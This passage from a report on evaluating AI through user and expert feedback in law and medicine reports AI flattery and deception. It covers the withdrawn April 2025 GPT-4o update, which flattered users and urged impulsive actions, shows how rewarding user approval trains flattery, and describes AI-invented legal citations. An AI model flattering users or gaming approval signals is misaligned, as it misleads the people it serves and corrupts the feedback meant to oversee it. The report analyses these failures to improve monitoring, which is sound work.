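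People who use AI without a lawyer have the fewest checks, because they have no supervising lawyer or paralegal to correct a draft. They account for 59% of the US entries in the public database. Liu and colleagues note that they also lack access to commercial legal databases and often don't know that AI can invent cases. If their opponent is unrepresented too, the judge or a clerk may be the first person who can check the filing. In May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court shifted some of this checking back to the people filing by requiring them to verify that their authorities exist, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

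### Client satisfaction and peer review of files

Legal aid in England and Wales uses both client feedback and expert review. The Legal Aid Agency, which funds the work, has used peer review since 2005 and carried out more than 6,600 reviews. The agency's *Independent Process Document v.8* calls peer review the best available method for measuring the quality of legal advice and work. Mental Health Law Online's *Peer review* explains that an experienced lawyer obtains 20 of a firm's files and marks 15 of them on a five-point scale from "failure in performance" to "excellence". The marks cover communication with the client, the advice and the work done.

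Peer review has the same sampling problem as a patient questionnaire. If a firm handles one case in 100 disastrously, there is only a 14% chance that 15 randomly chosen files will include such a case (1 − 0.99¹⁵). Every client could report a problem, but client feedback is trusted less than peer review. Criminal legal aid firms must collect it, but one defence lawyer called the feedback form "about the most meaningless form you've ever come across". Transform Justice, a UK charity, reports that firms often just send a text message at the end of the case, which few clients answer.

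Lawyers told the charity that clients mostly rate the result, giving good scores for an acquittal and bad ones for a prison sentence. The concern is reasonable, although lawyers have an interest in dismissing criticism. Suppose clients who win give an average of 4.5 out of 5 and those who lose give 3. A firm that wins 60% of its cases would average 3.9 and one that wins 40% would average 3.6, even if the second firm gave equally good advice in harder cases. Comparing winners only with winners would remove this effect but also hide any skill that helped the first firm win. Asking clients before they know the result would avoid the problem, although they couldn't yet answer questions about the result itself.

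*Contesting Professionalism* (Moorhead, Sherr and Paterson, 2003) compared lawyers with nonlawyers who gave legal-aid advice. It used clients' views, peer review and "model clients", who took part in simulated meetings with advisers. The study included cases that never led to legal proceedings, the kind that opponents and judges don't see.

Each method can reveal something the others miss. For example, a tenant might fall behind with her rent because the council paid her housing benefit late, and her adviser might never ask why. The tenant might still be satisfied because the adviser was kind and explained things clearly. A peer reviewer would find the advice sensible given the file, which wouldn't mention the benefit. Researchers who had written the part for a model client would know about the late payment and could see that the adviser hadn't asked.

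The same three methods would suit a legal help chatbot. Real users could report whether they understood the advice and managed to follow it, lawyers could judge the transcripts, and model clients could test whether the chatbot asks for facts that users don't know are important. Model clients would cost less than in the original study, since one person could hold dozens of typed conversations in a week. But they have nothing at stake and know their story well, so a frightened tenant who leaves out half the story would be a harder test for the chatbot.

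### Lawyers' ratings of judges

Judicial performance evaluation, in which lawyers rate the judges they have appeared before, is the closest thing law has to multisource feedback. Some US state programmes also survey jurors, litigants and court staff. As in medicine, the raters have seen the person at work, and the questions cover conduct as well as knowledge.

The *Las Vegas Review-Journal*, a newspaper, has run its own survey of lawyers in Clark County, Nevada, since 1992. Lawyers anonymously rate judges on subjects such as bias, courtesy and knowledge of the law, and say whether each should stay in office. The newspaper says its researchers exclude "no opinion" answers and average the rest into a summary score. The 2019 survey covered 89 judges. About 5,200 lawyers were invited and 674 (13%) took part, according to the newspaper's article *Clark County lawyers think 11 judges should be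 voted out of office*.

A response rate this low can distort a score badly. Suppose 80% of lawyers want to keep a certain judge, but only 10% of these supporters answer the survey, compared with 25% of critics. The overall response rate would be 13%, as in Clark County, and the judge's approval would appear to be 62%. Inviting more lawyers wouldn't help if critics remained more willing to answer. A survey about a legal AI system could have the same problem, since lawyers who have recently lost time to a fake citation may be the most likely to reply.

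The Clark County surveys also appear to be biased. In *Are Judicial Performance Evaluations Fair to Women and Minorities?*, Gill, Lazos and Waters (2011) analysed ratings from 1998 to 2008 and found that women and minority judges scored consistently and significantly lower than men and white judges. Objective measures of performance did not explain the differences. The researchers describe this as consistent with unconscious bias. Their caution is appropriate because, as with the nurses' ratings of residents, an objective measure may miss some of what a rater sees.

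Critics replied that Nevada's evaluations are unusual. Rebecca Gill acknowledges this objection in UNLV's *Judging Judges*, where she calls the Clark County work a small pilot study and says she needed broader data. *Implicit Gender Bias in State-Sponsored Judicial Performance Evaluations* (Gill and Retzl, 2013) therefore examines evaluations from Colorado's state-run programme between 2002 and 2012. The Clark County results alone don't show that official programmes have the same bias, especially programmes that also survey jurors and court staff.

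Gill suggests that voters who use the newspaper's survey add about 10 to 12 points to women judges' scores. If 70% of lawyers recommended keeping a woman judge, a voter would treat this as about 80% to 82%. The correction is crude because it gives every woman the same increase, including any whom the lawyers rated fairly. It also depends on estimates from past surveys, so it could become wrong if lawyers' attitudes changed.

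Raters could be prejudiced against the people who use an AI system, even though the system itself has no sex or race. Judges and clerks who have seen many poor filings from people without lawyers may come to expect poor work from them, and mark down a sound AI-drafted document that one of them files. A court could check for this by asking clerks to rate the same documents with and without a lawyer's name on the front page.

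## What happens after the ratings are collected

Ratings improve care only if they change what the doctor or the AI system does next. Doctors can read their feedback and change nothing. Training a model on its feedback changes it more reliably but can also make it worse.

### Whether doctors change

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of multisource feedback in improving the professional practice* (Ferguson, Wakeling and Bowie, 2014) reviews 16 papers on what doctors did after receiving multisource feedback. In 15 of them, the only evidence of change was what the doctors themselves reported, and some of those doctors reported only that they intended to change. The 16 papers cover 11 studies, because five describe the same group of family doctors and two others describe a single study.

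The exception was a randomized trial with 36 paediatricians. The 18 who received feedback improved more than the other 18 at communicating with patients and families, finishing tasks on time and taking responsibility. The estimated benefit for communication was 35%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 11% to 58%. These doctors also had a coaching session, and no group had coaching alone, so the trial can't show whether the ratings or the coaching helped. A later study at one hospital, *Impact of implementing multisource feedback on behaviors of young doctors*, still relied on what doctors said about themselves.

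Doctors who think their feedback is good have little reason to change. For *Challenges in multisource feedback* (2007), Sargeant and colleagues interviewed 28 Canadian family doctors, 12 with high scores and 16 with average or lower ones. Fifteen took their feedback as confirmation of how they already worked and changed nothing. The other 13 saw criticism in at least one area, and seven of them reported making changes, mostly in how they communicated with patients and the team and seldom in clinical competence.

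Overeem, Wollersheim and colleagues (2012), in *Factors predicting doctors’ reporting of performance change in response to multisource feedback*, surveyed specialists at 26 Dutch hospitals six months after they received feedback. About half replied, and 55% of those said they had changed at least one aspect of their performance. Doctors with lower scores from medical colleagues were more likely to report a change, but the correlation was weak (−0.20). Scores from coworkers and patients had almost no relation to reported change, even though coworkers had given the most reliable scores in the earlier Dutch study. An older Canadian study found that low scores from every group were associated with change, so the Dutch result may not hold elsewhere.

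The mentor seemed to matter much more than the scores. Each Dutch specialist discussed the results with a mentor, a colleague from another specialty who had been offered a day's training. Doctors' opinions of their mentors correlated at 0.57 with reported change, so on their own they account for about 32% of its variation, compared with about 4% for medical colleagues' scores. The 32% is probably too high, because doctors rated the mentor and reported their own changes on the same form, and a doctor who found the whole exercise worthwhile would tend to give high answers throughout. One of the questions about the mentor was also about how much self-insight the doctor had gained.

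Still, other evidence also favours a facilitator. Ferguson and colleagues found that doctors who received only a written report often wanted help interpreting it. Alberta's original programme sent doctors a report without a facilitator, and in 2015 the regulator asked all 9,021 fully licensed doctors in the province what they thought of the programme. In *Survey of physician attitudes to using multisource feedback for competence assessment* (Ashworth, Kain and colleagues, 2020), the 2,215 who answered gave it 5.58 out of 10 for motivating improvement, where 5 meant "fairly". One doctor wrote, "I do not know one MD who actually pays it much attention". The low scores surprised the researchers, who included the regulator's staff. The province's new programme, MSF360, includes a call with a facilitator.

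Ratings of Alberta's family doctors rose over time. *Changes in performance* (2008) compared two rounds of feedback five years apart and concluded that improvements are likely to be small to moderate. But Ferguson and colleagues point out that much else could have changed in that time. The doctors had gained experience, and since they chose their own colleague raters, they might have chosen kinder ones the second time.

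### Written comments and numbers

Doctors generally find comments more useful than scores. In *User perceptions of multi-source feedback tools for junior doctors*, Burford and colleagues surveyed people in northern England who had used either the TAB form, which relies mainly on comments, or the mini-PAT, which relies mainly on numbers. Trainees rated the usefulness of comments at about 3.8 out of 5 and of numbers at about 2.9. The paper reports that raters preferred giving numbers, but by its averages they also found comments slightly more useful (3.7 and 3.5). The two forms took raters about the same time, an average of between 13 and 14 minutes each.

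Only 31% of trainees agreed that the feedback had been useful and valuable to their learning. On average, trainees using either form leaned towards disagreeing that they had changed or would change their behaviour.

A comment can tell a doctor what to change. A trainee's score of 3 out of 5 for teamwork could reflect lateness, rudeness or poor handovers, while a comment that "she leaves before the night team arrives" identifies one thing to fix. Ferguson and colleagues found that several comments about the same behaviour made doctors more likely to accept the criticism. But almost half of the raters in northern England had based their feedback partly on discussions with colleagues, so three similar comments might come from one incident that all three raters had heard about.

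### Who receives feedback on an AI system

Several organisations can act on feedback about a clinical AI system. The hospital decides where staff use it and can switch it off, but usually only the vendor can change the software. A regulator or accreditor can compare reports from many hospitals.

Hospitals need to share reports outside their own walls because rare faults are hard to recognize from one hospital's cases. Suppose a system puts a wrong drug dose in one of every 100,000 notes. A hospital that produces 50,000 notes a year would have one such error every two years on average, and staff might treat it as a one-off. A vendor with 40 hospitals of that size could learn of about 20 cases a year if staff noticed them and the hospitals reported them.

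In September 2025, the Joint Commission, the main US hospital accreditor, published guidance on the use of AI in healthcare with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a clinician-led group that includes industry. According to Katten's *New Joint Commission Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, hospitals should decide who is responsible for monitoring AI tools, check the tools' outputs regularly and set up a process for reporting errors to the relevant parties. They should also settle monitoring duties in contract negotiations with vendors. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI* adds that hospitals should keep in touch with vendors about changes in the tools' performance. The guidance also encourages hospitals to make voluntary, blinded reports of AI safety events to independent organisations.

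Blinded reports may make hospitals more candid, but they could make it harder for a vendor to find the faulty output in its logs. Because the reports are unsolicited, they would probably miss most problems, as hospital incident reports do.

Yoo, Ratican and colleagues write in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* that the guidance isn't binding but shares themes with US Food and Drug Administration guidance on AI-enabled medical devices. According to *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), it is unclear who in the US must validate these models and who pays when something goes wrong.

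The Joint Commission added a voluntary certification in June 2026 (Digital Health Insights, 2026). The first went to Hackensack Meridian Health, a New Jersey health system, in August. Hospitals earn it by demonstrating governance, safeguards, monitoring and staff education, according to 24x7's *Joint Commission Releases Voluntary Responsible Use AI Healthcare Certification*. A certificate therefore shows that a hospital has a way to monitor its AI tools, but not that any particular tool works well.

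### Reflecting on ratings and training on them

Doctors can decide whether to believe their ratings. This is one reason feedback often changes nothing, but it also protects patients when the ratings are wrong. If patients mark a doctor down for refusing unnecessary antibiotics, she can understand why they were unhappy and keep refusing.

A developer can use ratings in reinforcement learning, a training method in which the model writes answers, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores come from "reward signals", which may include accuracy, safety and users' approval. If users approve of both good advice and flattery, training on approval encourages both, so another reward signal has to discourage the flattery.

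Suppose a developer scores each answer for accuracy and for approval, multiplies the approval score by a weight w and adds the two. An honest answer scores 0.8 for accuracy and 0.5 for approval. A flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. Their totals are

honest: 0.8 + 0.5w

flattering: 0.7 + 0.9w

The flattering answer scores higher than the honest one only when w, the weight on approval, is above 0.25. A developer who raises w slightly can therefore teach the model to flatter instead of answering honestly, even though accuracy still counts.

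### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Something like this happened in April 2025 with the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed the model's use of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). The company said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, as experiments on flattery have also found. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not say how much each change had contributed.

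OpenAI checked the new model in several ways before releasing it. Three of them bear on the sycophancy:

| Check | Result | Why it didn't stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of behaviour | Generally good | No release test tracked sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | The trial measured approval, preferences and use, which flattery can raise |
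| Hands-on testing by experts | Some thought the model felt slightly off | OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response |

The company had to choose between favourable numbers and a few experts' subjective doubts. It released the model because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

Other accounts suggest that the experts' warning was stronger. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, which reprints a New York Times investigation, says that users preferred this version and were more likely to return to it daily, but that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said it felt off. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, a summary of the same investigation, the team found the model too sycophantic, and management approved it to prioritise engagement.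 OpenAI says that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. The discrepancy matters because managers can overrule a vague concern more easily than a specific one.

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, the company had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so a mistake in one update could affect far more people than any doctor treats.

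OpenAI said in its first statement on the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That may help with users who tire of flattery, but not with those who never learn that the advice they got was bad. OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy and to block releases over concerns about a model's behaviour, even when user trials look good.

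In this case, user ratings helped to cause a failure that some experts had noticed, which is the reverse of what multisource feedback is supposed to achieve. But the experts had talked with the model themselves rather than reading transcripts afterwards, so they had some experience as users as well as professional judgement. Users also helped to expose the problem after the release, when many complained publicly about the flattery. A complaint about a week of flattery identifies the fault in a way that a thumbs-up on one pleasant answer can't, although both are user feedback.

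### Two companies that use clinicians' feedback

Canvas Medical, a US health-records company, collected expert ratings and user comments on Hyperscribe, its AI system that listens to a doctor's visit and updates the patient's chart. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) reports that 20 clinicians wrote 1,646 rubrics, which are lists of what a good note should contain, for 823 cases. An AI model then used the rubrics to score notes from seven versions of Hyperscribe. Canvas funded the work, and several of the researchers developed the system.

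The median score was 84% for the first version and stayed between 83% and 84% through the fourth, while the team changed prompts and data formats. It jumped when the company switched to newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and was about 95% for the last three versions, so Shah and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to those models. The rubrics helped the company measure the improvement, but the clinicians' feedback may have contributed little to it.

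User comments revealed other problems. Clinicians who used Hyperscribe with real patients left 107 comments between September and December 2025, and 22 concerned the controls and workflow. One clinician couldn't stop a recording after pausing it, and the company redesigned the controls. Shah and colleagues say the rubrics could not detect this problem because they score only the finished note. This is small but direct evidence that users of a clinical AI can report failures that expert review of its output misses.

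Users and rubric writers noticed some of the same errors. A user reported that Hyperscribe had recorded a father's psychiatric problems as the patient's own. The rubric writers, who worked from transcripts, found that it had recorded clinicians' personal anecdotes as patients' histories. The company rewrote the instructions for identifying speakers and changed its speech-recognition provider. Only two later comments mentioned the problem.

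Shah and colleagues also report that the share of comments describing errors fell from 79% in September to 30% in December, while positive comments rose from 14% to 45%. These are percentages of comments, not visits, and could come from as few as 14 comments in September and 20 in December. The error share would also fall if frustrated clinicians stopped commenting. Counting comments also gives a stuck button the same weight as a dangerous error. The company lists "cross-patient data contamination" as an example of a problem needing longer investigation, which presumably means that one patient's data reached another's chart.

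Hippocratic AI relies more heavily on clinicians' ratings to train its system, Polaris, which holds telephone conversations with patients. *Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026), the company's own account, reports that more than 7,000 clinicians have made over 500,000 test calls. Their judgements help train the parts of Polaris that check its advice and keep it within safety rules. The company also trains automated raters on clinicians' judgements, which score every call for qualities such as empathy and clarity.

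Mukherjee and colleagues report that the share of calls with correct advice, as judged by doctors and nurses rather than automated raters, rose from 93.2% in the first version of Polaris to 99.9% in the fourth. However, in the company's large safety study before deployment, reviewers examined the concerns that clinicians had flagged during test calls. If unflagged calls counted as correct, any error a clinician missed would make Polaris look safer than it was. The final version in that study had a measured error rate of 0.42%, so if clinicians had flagged only half of the errors, the true rate would have been 0.84%. Outside review is more important because the company sells Polaris and benefits from a high safety score.

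### Why ratings used for training can't be an independent check

Automated raters could also repeat the clinicians' mistakes. If the clinicians in the test calls seldom objected when Polaris reassured a patient too early, a system trained on their judgements could learn to reassure patients too early, and an automated rater trained on the same judgements would give it high marks. Scoring every call wouldn't help, because the rater would make the same mistake on all of them.

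Once a developer has trained a system on a set of ratings, high scores from the same source are no longer independent evidence that the system is good, because the training has pushed it towards whatever earns those scores. OpenAI's user trial had this weakness, since it measured users' approval of a model that the company had just trained partly on users' approval.

Testing a system on ratings set aside from training doesn't reveal biases that all the ratings share. A hospital might collect 2,000 patient ratings, train a system on half and test it on the rest. The test would show whether what the system learned applies beyond the first 1,000 conversations. But if patients in both halves prefer flattery, a flattering system will pass. To detect that, the hospital needs evidence with a different source of error, such as later diagnoses or a clinician's check of the facts. Hippocratic AI did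 something similar for the forms that Polaris fills in. People rechecked every field in a random 2.5% of calls and had to correct fewer than 0.2% of the fields.

Ratings used to choose between versions also stop being a fair measure of the chosen version, even without any training. Suppose 34 patients rate each of seven equally good versions, with ratings as noisy as those in the GMC survey. The highest-scoring version would on average appear about 0.09 points better than it really is, by luck alone. Asking new patients to rate that version would remove this error, but not the bias from a shared preference for flattery.

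Developers can learn from feedback and still use it to check the system. When Canvas's engineers read that Hyperscribe had confused a patient with her father, they fixed how it identified speakers rather than training it to get better comments. If clinicians stop reporting the error while using the system as much as before, the fix has probably worked.

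## How a feedback scheme for an AI system could be built and tested

Hospitals already collect comments on their AI systems, but comments alone don't show how often a system fails or how many failures go unreported. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025), Dai, Raji and colleagues propose schemes in which anyone affected by an AI system can report a bad experience. An administrator looks for patterns in the reports and acts when certain patterns appear. Dai and colleagues knew of no public scheme of this kind in mainstream use for AI. The design below is an untested illustration.

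### A scheme for a discharge assistant

A feedback scheme could evaluate an AI assistant that drafts the discharge summary for a patient's family doctor, prepares written instructions for the patient and answers the patient's questions on a tablet. Four groups deal with the assistant, and each answers "yes", "no" or "could not judge" to questions about what they saw themselves.

| Rater group | Questions | When |
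|---|---|---|
| Patients or carers | Did it get anything wrong about you? Was there a question you couldn't ask it? Were you able to follow its instructions at home? | At discharge, and after two weeks for the last question |
| Ward nurses | Did you correct anything? Did the instructions arrive before the patient was ready to leave? Did you have to explain them again? | End of the shift |
| Discharging doctors | Did you change a drug, dose or diagnosis in the draft? Did it leave out anything important? Did it describe anything that never happened? | On signing the summary |
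| Family doctors and community pharmacists | Did the summary arrive before you saw the patient? Did the medicines match the prescription? Did you have to telephone the hospital? | First contact after discharge |

The questions ask about events because a nurse who likes the assistant can still remember correcting a dose. The answer option "Could not judge" keeps people who saw nothing from being counted as satisfied. If most pharmacists choose that option for a question, the hospital should remove the question from the pharmacists' form.

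Each form ends with a box where the rater describes any problem, like the concern box on the Team Assessment of Behaviour. Staff and patients can also use the box when nobody has sent them a form. The software attaches the encounter number and its own version number so an investigator can find the right transcript.

Dai and Raji's team describe three possible administrators: the developer, the organisation that uses the system, and an outside body. The developer and the hospital both have an interest in good scores, so an outside body runs this scheme. Each week it draws a random sample of discharges, including those where the patient gave up on the assistant, and sends out the forms. Campbell and colleagues considered an outside organisation vital for any large-scale use of the GMC questionnaires. They also warned that the administrative workload was significant and that perhaps 20% of the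 colleagues giving feedback would want paper forms.

The hospital names one person, such as a pharmacist in its patient-safety team, who must investigate every concern. She reads the transcript, compares it with the chart and telephones the patient if necessary. She then records whether the fault was real, whether it harmed anyone and what the hospital did about it. Canvas Medical, the company behind Hyperscribe, already links each user comment to an investigation record. Shah and colleagues list six possible outcomes, including a fix, a feature request and "customer education", for cases where the system worked as designed but the clinician expected something else. None of these shows whether a patient was harmed, so a hospital would need to add that.

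The investigator also needs a written standard for what counts as a failure. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial AI scribes, which turn a doctor's conversation with a patient into a note, on 142 recorded or scripted consultations. A panel of AI models confirmed at least one failure in 31.3% of the 565 notes, and a doctor who checked 21 of the confirmed failures upheld 20. But when the researchers reviewed a fifth of the notes again under different standards, the share with a confirmed failure ranged from 28% to 97%. If a hospital changed its standard when it updated the software, its failure rate could triple even if the new version was no worse.

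The hospital should decide in advance which reports lead to which actions. For example, it might call the patient the same day if it confirms an error in a drug dose. After two confirmed reports of the same fault, it might switch off the affected function until the vendor explains the fault.

### What to compare when there is only one system

To calculate G, a researcher must first choose what the scores should tell apart, which *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) calls the "object of measurement". In the GMC survey, the objects of measurement were doctors. A hospital with only one discharge assistant has nothing to compare it with, so it can't calculate G, however many nurses fill in the form.

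The hospital can still estimate a result's precision. If nurses report a correction on 10% of 400 forms, the 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points. That is precise enough to check the assistant against a fixed limit, such as corrections in no more than 15% of discharges. To learn more, the hospital has to compare versions of the assistant, sites or groups of patients.

To compare two versions with an 80% chance of detecting a rise in corrections from 10% to 15%, the hospital would need about 680 forms for each version. About 200 for each would be enough to detect a rise to 20%. Past patients can't give feedback on a version they never used, but a developer can run their old cases through it for expert review. Canvas did this for 823 cases, using rubrics that clinicians had already written, at a computing cost of about $3,600 per version.

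G becomes usable again across many sites. The national survey described in *Extended opening hours and patient experience of general practice in England* averaged 113 responses per practice, which gave most measures a reliability of at least 0.85. By the formula used earlier for doctors, those measures would need at most 47 responses per practice to reach a G of 0.70. But only 34.3% of patients replied, so getting 113 responses took about 330 questionnaires per practice.

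Hospitals running the same assistant may differ less from one another than English general practices do, in which case each hospital would need more responses. *Closing the patient experience chasm*, a study of an inpatient questionnaire, found that the hospital and the department each explained at most 5% of the variation in scores. If the site explained only 0.5% of the variation in ratings of an assistant, reaching a G of 0.70 would take about 460 responses per site. *The discriminative power of patient experience surveys* warns that the number of patients to approach can reach thousands when providers barely differ. A difference between sites may also have little to do with the software, since one hospital might have trained its nurses better.

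Comparing groups of patients can show whether a system works badly for some of them. If 8% of patients need an interpreter, a random sample of 500 forms includes only about 40 from this group, and a 10% problem rate among them has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. The outside body should send extra forms to small groups that are likely to have trouble.

Software updates complicate all of these comparisons, because a rating describes only the version that the rater used. Fox and colleagues had no version numbers for the three scribe products in *One note in three*, so they could only date their notes. About a fifth of the notes were made some weeks before the rest, and nobody outside the companies could tell whether the software had changed in between. A hospital can require version numbers and notice of updates in its contract. If it collects 500 nurses' forms a year and the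 vendor updates the assistant monthly, it gets only about 42 per version, so it may do better to collect most of them in the weeks after a major update.

Individual concerns stay relevant for longer than average ratings. For example, if a nurse reports that the assistant left out an allergy, the concern should stay open after an update until someone has tested the new version on the same case.

### Looking for a failure in 1 of 200 encounters

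Average scores can hide serious failures. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, clinicians at a Dutch hospital scored 292 pairs of summaries without knowing which ones AI had written. The median total was 14 out of 15 for both the AI's and the doctors' summaries, but both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the doctors' summaries and only 85.3% of the AI's, and they rejected nine AI summaries (3.1%).

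Rarer failures are even harder to find. Suppose the discharge assistant leaves a new blood thinner out of the instructions for 1 patient in 200. Experts who read 200 random transcripts have a 63% chance of finding at least one such failure (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). They would have to read 598 for a 95% chance. These figures assume that the experts recognise every failure they read. If they recognise only half, their chance with 200 transcripts falls to 39%.

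Staff see far more encounters than experts can read. If the assistant fails in 50 of 10,000 encounters, and staff notice 30% of the failures and report 20% of those they notice, the hospital receives about three true reports. If staff also send one false report per 1,000 encounters, about ten false reports arrive too, and the investigator has about 13 cases to open. The chance that at least one true report arrives is 95% (1 − 0.94⁵⁰), about the same as the chance that experts would find at least one failure by reading 598 transcripts.

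The 30% is an assumption, but evidence from Kenya suggests that it is not absurd. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, doctors reviewed 1,469 records from 16 clinics and found that the AI had given harmful advice in 115 encounters. The advice appeared in the clinician's final notes in 67 of these, so clinicians noticed and rejected it in at most 48 (42%), and probably fewer, since some may have ignored the advice without reading it.

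The example assumes that staff report 6% of failures, which may be too high. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied 50,123 visits at a US hospital system where doctors used an AI scribe and could comment on each note. Doctors commented on 467 notes, or 0.93%. If the notes from all these visits were flawed as often as the ones in *One note in three*, doctors commented on at most about 3% of flawed notes. The comparison is rough, because the products may differ and many flaws were probably too small to be worth reporting.

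A few people also do most of the reporting. Only 55 of the 470 doctors sent any comments, and one of them sent 151. A failure that affected only the other 415 doctors' patients would have produced no reports, so the 95% chance in the example is optimistic. Dai and colleagues point out that doctors may correct an error without reporting it, so a lack of comments doesn't show that a scribe is safe. In a hospital AI system described in *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (2026), only 1.6% of users gave explicit feedback.

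Sending forms to people who never report anything helps detect common problems, but not so much rare ones. A sample of 500 discharges would contain only two or three of the blood-thinner failures, so the concern box has to stay open for all 10,000 encounters.

Some failures don't show up in the transcript. If the tablet's speaker breaks on one ward, a patient with poor eyesight might never hear the instructions, even though the transcript contains every word. Experts would find no sign of this whether they read 200 transcripts or all 10,000. A report from the patient or a nurse might be the hospital's only evidence.

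### When several groups miss the same failure

Asking several groups should catch more failures than asking one. If nurses notice a share a of the failures, patients b and pharmacists c, the chance that at least one group notices a given failure is

1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c).

With shares of 30%, 20% and 10%, the formula gives 50%. But it holds only if the groups miss failures independently, meaning that patients and pharmacists are as likely to notice a failure the nurses missed as any other.

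The missing blood thinner could easily violate this condition. If the assistant leaves the drug off its medicines list and copies that list into the summary, the patient's leaflet and the pharmacist's letter, all three documents will omit it. The nurse who checks the leaflet against the summary will find no conflict, and the pharmacist will have no reason to query a drug that nobody mentioned.

Suppose half of all failures are like this and nobody notices them, while nurses, patients and pharmacists notice 60%, 40% and 20% of the rest. The groups' overall rates are still 30%, 20% and 10%, but together they now catch only 40% of failures. A fourth group given the same documents could not raise the total above 50%.

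People who see the same wrong advice can also make the same mistake. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. If two such readers otherwise erred independently, both would be wrong about 3% of the time with correct suggestions and 30% of the time with wrong ones. The hospital most needs a second reader when the AI is wrong, but that reader is then less likely to catch the first reader's mistake.

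Software reviewers also share blind spots. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), researchers planted eight types of fault in the work of clinical AI systems and asked several language models to find them. Most of the models missed 18 of the more serious faults, all of them clinical values that the AI had reported incorrectly.

Groups that see different things can together catch more failures than the formula predicts. Suppose half of the failures happen in front of nurses, who notice 60% of them, and the other half happen at home, where patients notice 40%. The two groups together catch 50% of all failures, compared with 44% if their misses were independent. A hospital that can survey only two groups should therefore choose two that see different parts of the assistant's work, even if a third group notices more failures than one of them.

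### An experiment with planted faults

Nobody knows the real values of a, b and c for a clinical AI system, and they would be hard to measure in an ordinary trial. A failure that occurs in 1 of 200 encounters would happen about 21 times among the roughly 4,120 inpatients whom Li and colleagues assigned to OrthoPilot, and staff would report about one of those failures. Researchers also couldn't count failures that nobody noticed.

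Researchers could solve both problems by planting faults in a simulated ward. Actors would play patients, while real nurses, doctors and pharmacists did their usual work with the discharge assistant. The researchers would secretly introduce a fault in randomly chosen encounters. The participants would fill in the forms, and experts would read the transcripts and final documents without knowing which encounters contained faults. The researchers would use the encounters without faults to measure how often each group raises a false alarm.

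| Planted fault | Visible to experts? | Who might notice it |
|---|---|---|
| A dose ten times too high in the summary | Yes | Doctors, pharmacists, experts |
| A new drug missing from every document | Only if they also have the chart | Doctors, experts with the chart |
| Instructions that arrive after the patient has left | No | Nurses |
| A tablet that goes silent halfway through | No | Patients, nurses |
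| Correct advice that the patient's home makes impossible to follow | No | Patients |

The experiment would test the predictions in the last column. If nurses and patients missed most of the faults that experts can't see, there would be little reason to run the scheme. The researchers should also interview participants afterwards to learn whether they noticed the faults they didn't report. Participants who noticed a fault need an easier form, and those who missed it need different information.

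To distinguish a detection rate of 30% from one of 50%, the study would need about 90 faulty encounters for each rate. That makes 180 faulty encounters, 90 with faults that experts can see and 90 with faults they can't. If one encounter in four had a fault, the study would need 720 encounters in total, or 240 hours of acting at 20 minutes each.

Even one fault in four is far more than staff would meet in practice, and participants who keep finding faults will start looking for them, so the experiment would probably overestimate how many faults staff notice on a normal shift. Dratsch's team made their first ten suggestions correct so that the radiologists would trust the system, and a ward simulation could start the same way. The simulation still couldn't show what patients discover at home, because the actors playing them don't take a new drug home.

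Researchers have already tried parts of this design. Nursing schools use a "Room of Horrors", a simulated patient room with hidden hazards. *Patient safety in the 'Room of Horrors' simulation* studied student, novice and experienced nurses in such a room. *Room of errors simulation for improving patient safety knowledge* describes a version with 23 staged errors in six categories, including medication, patient identification and prescriptions. A researcher could add a faulty AI discharge assistant to the hazards, though neither room was designed to test an AI system.

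Other studies show that good faults are hard to plant. A fault that doctors consider harmless is a poor test of whether nurses notice danger. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), 12 reviewers, including doctors, medical students, physiotherapists and a pharmacist, examined errors that researchers had inserted into AI answers to medical questions. They thought 80.3% of the errors would change the diagnosis or treatment, but two reviewers of the same error agreed only 69.2% of the time.

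Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tried to remove single facts from clinical notes without leaving a trace. Only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks. Most of the others failed because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the altered note no longer read naturally.

No published study appears to have compared nurses, patients and expert reviewers on the same planted faults during live use of an AI system.

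### Costs and cheaper alternatives

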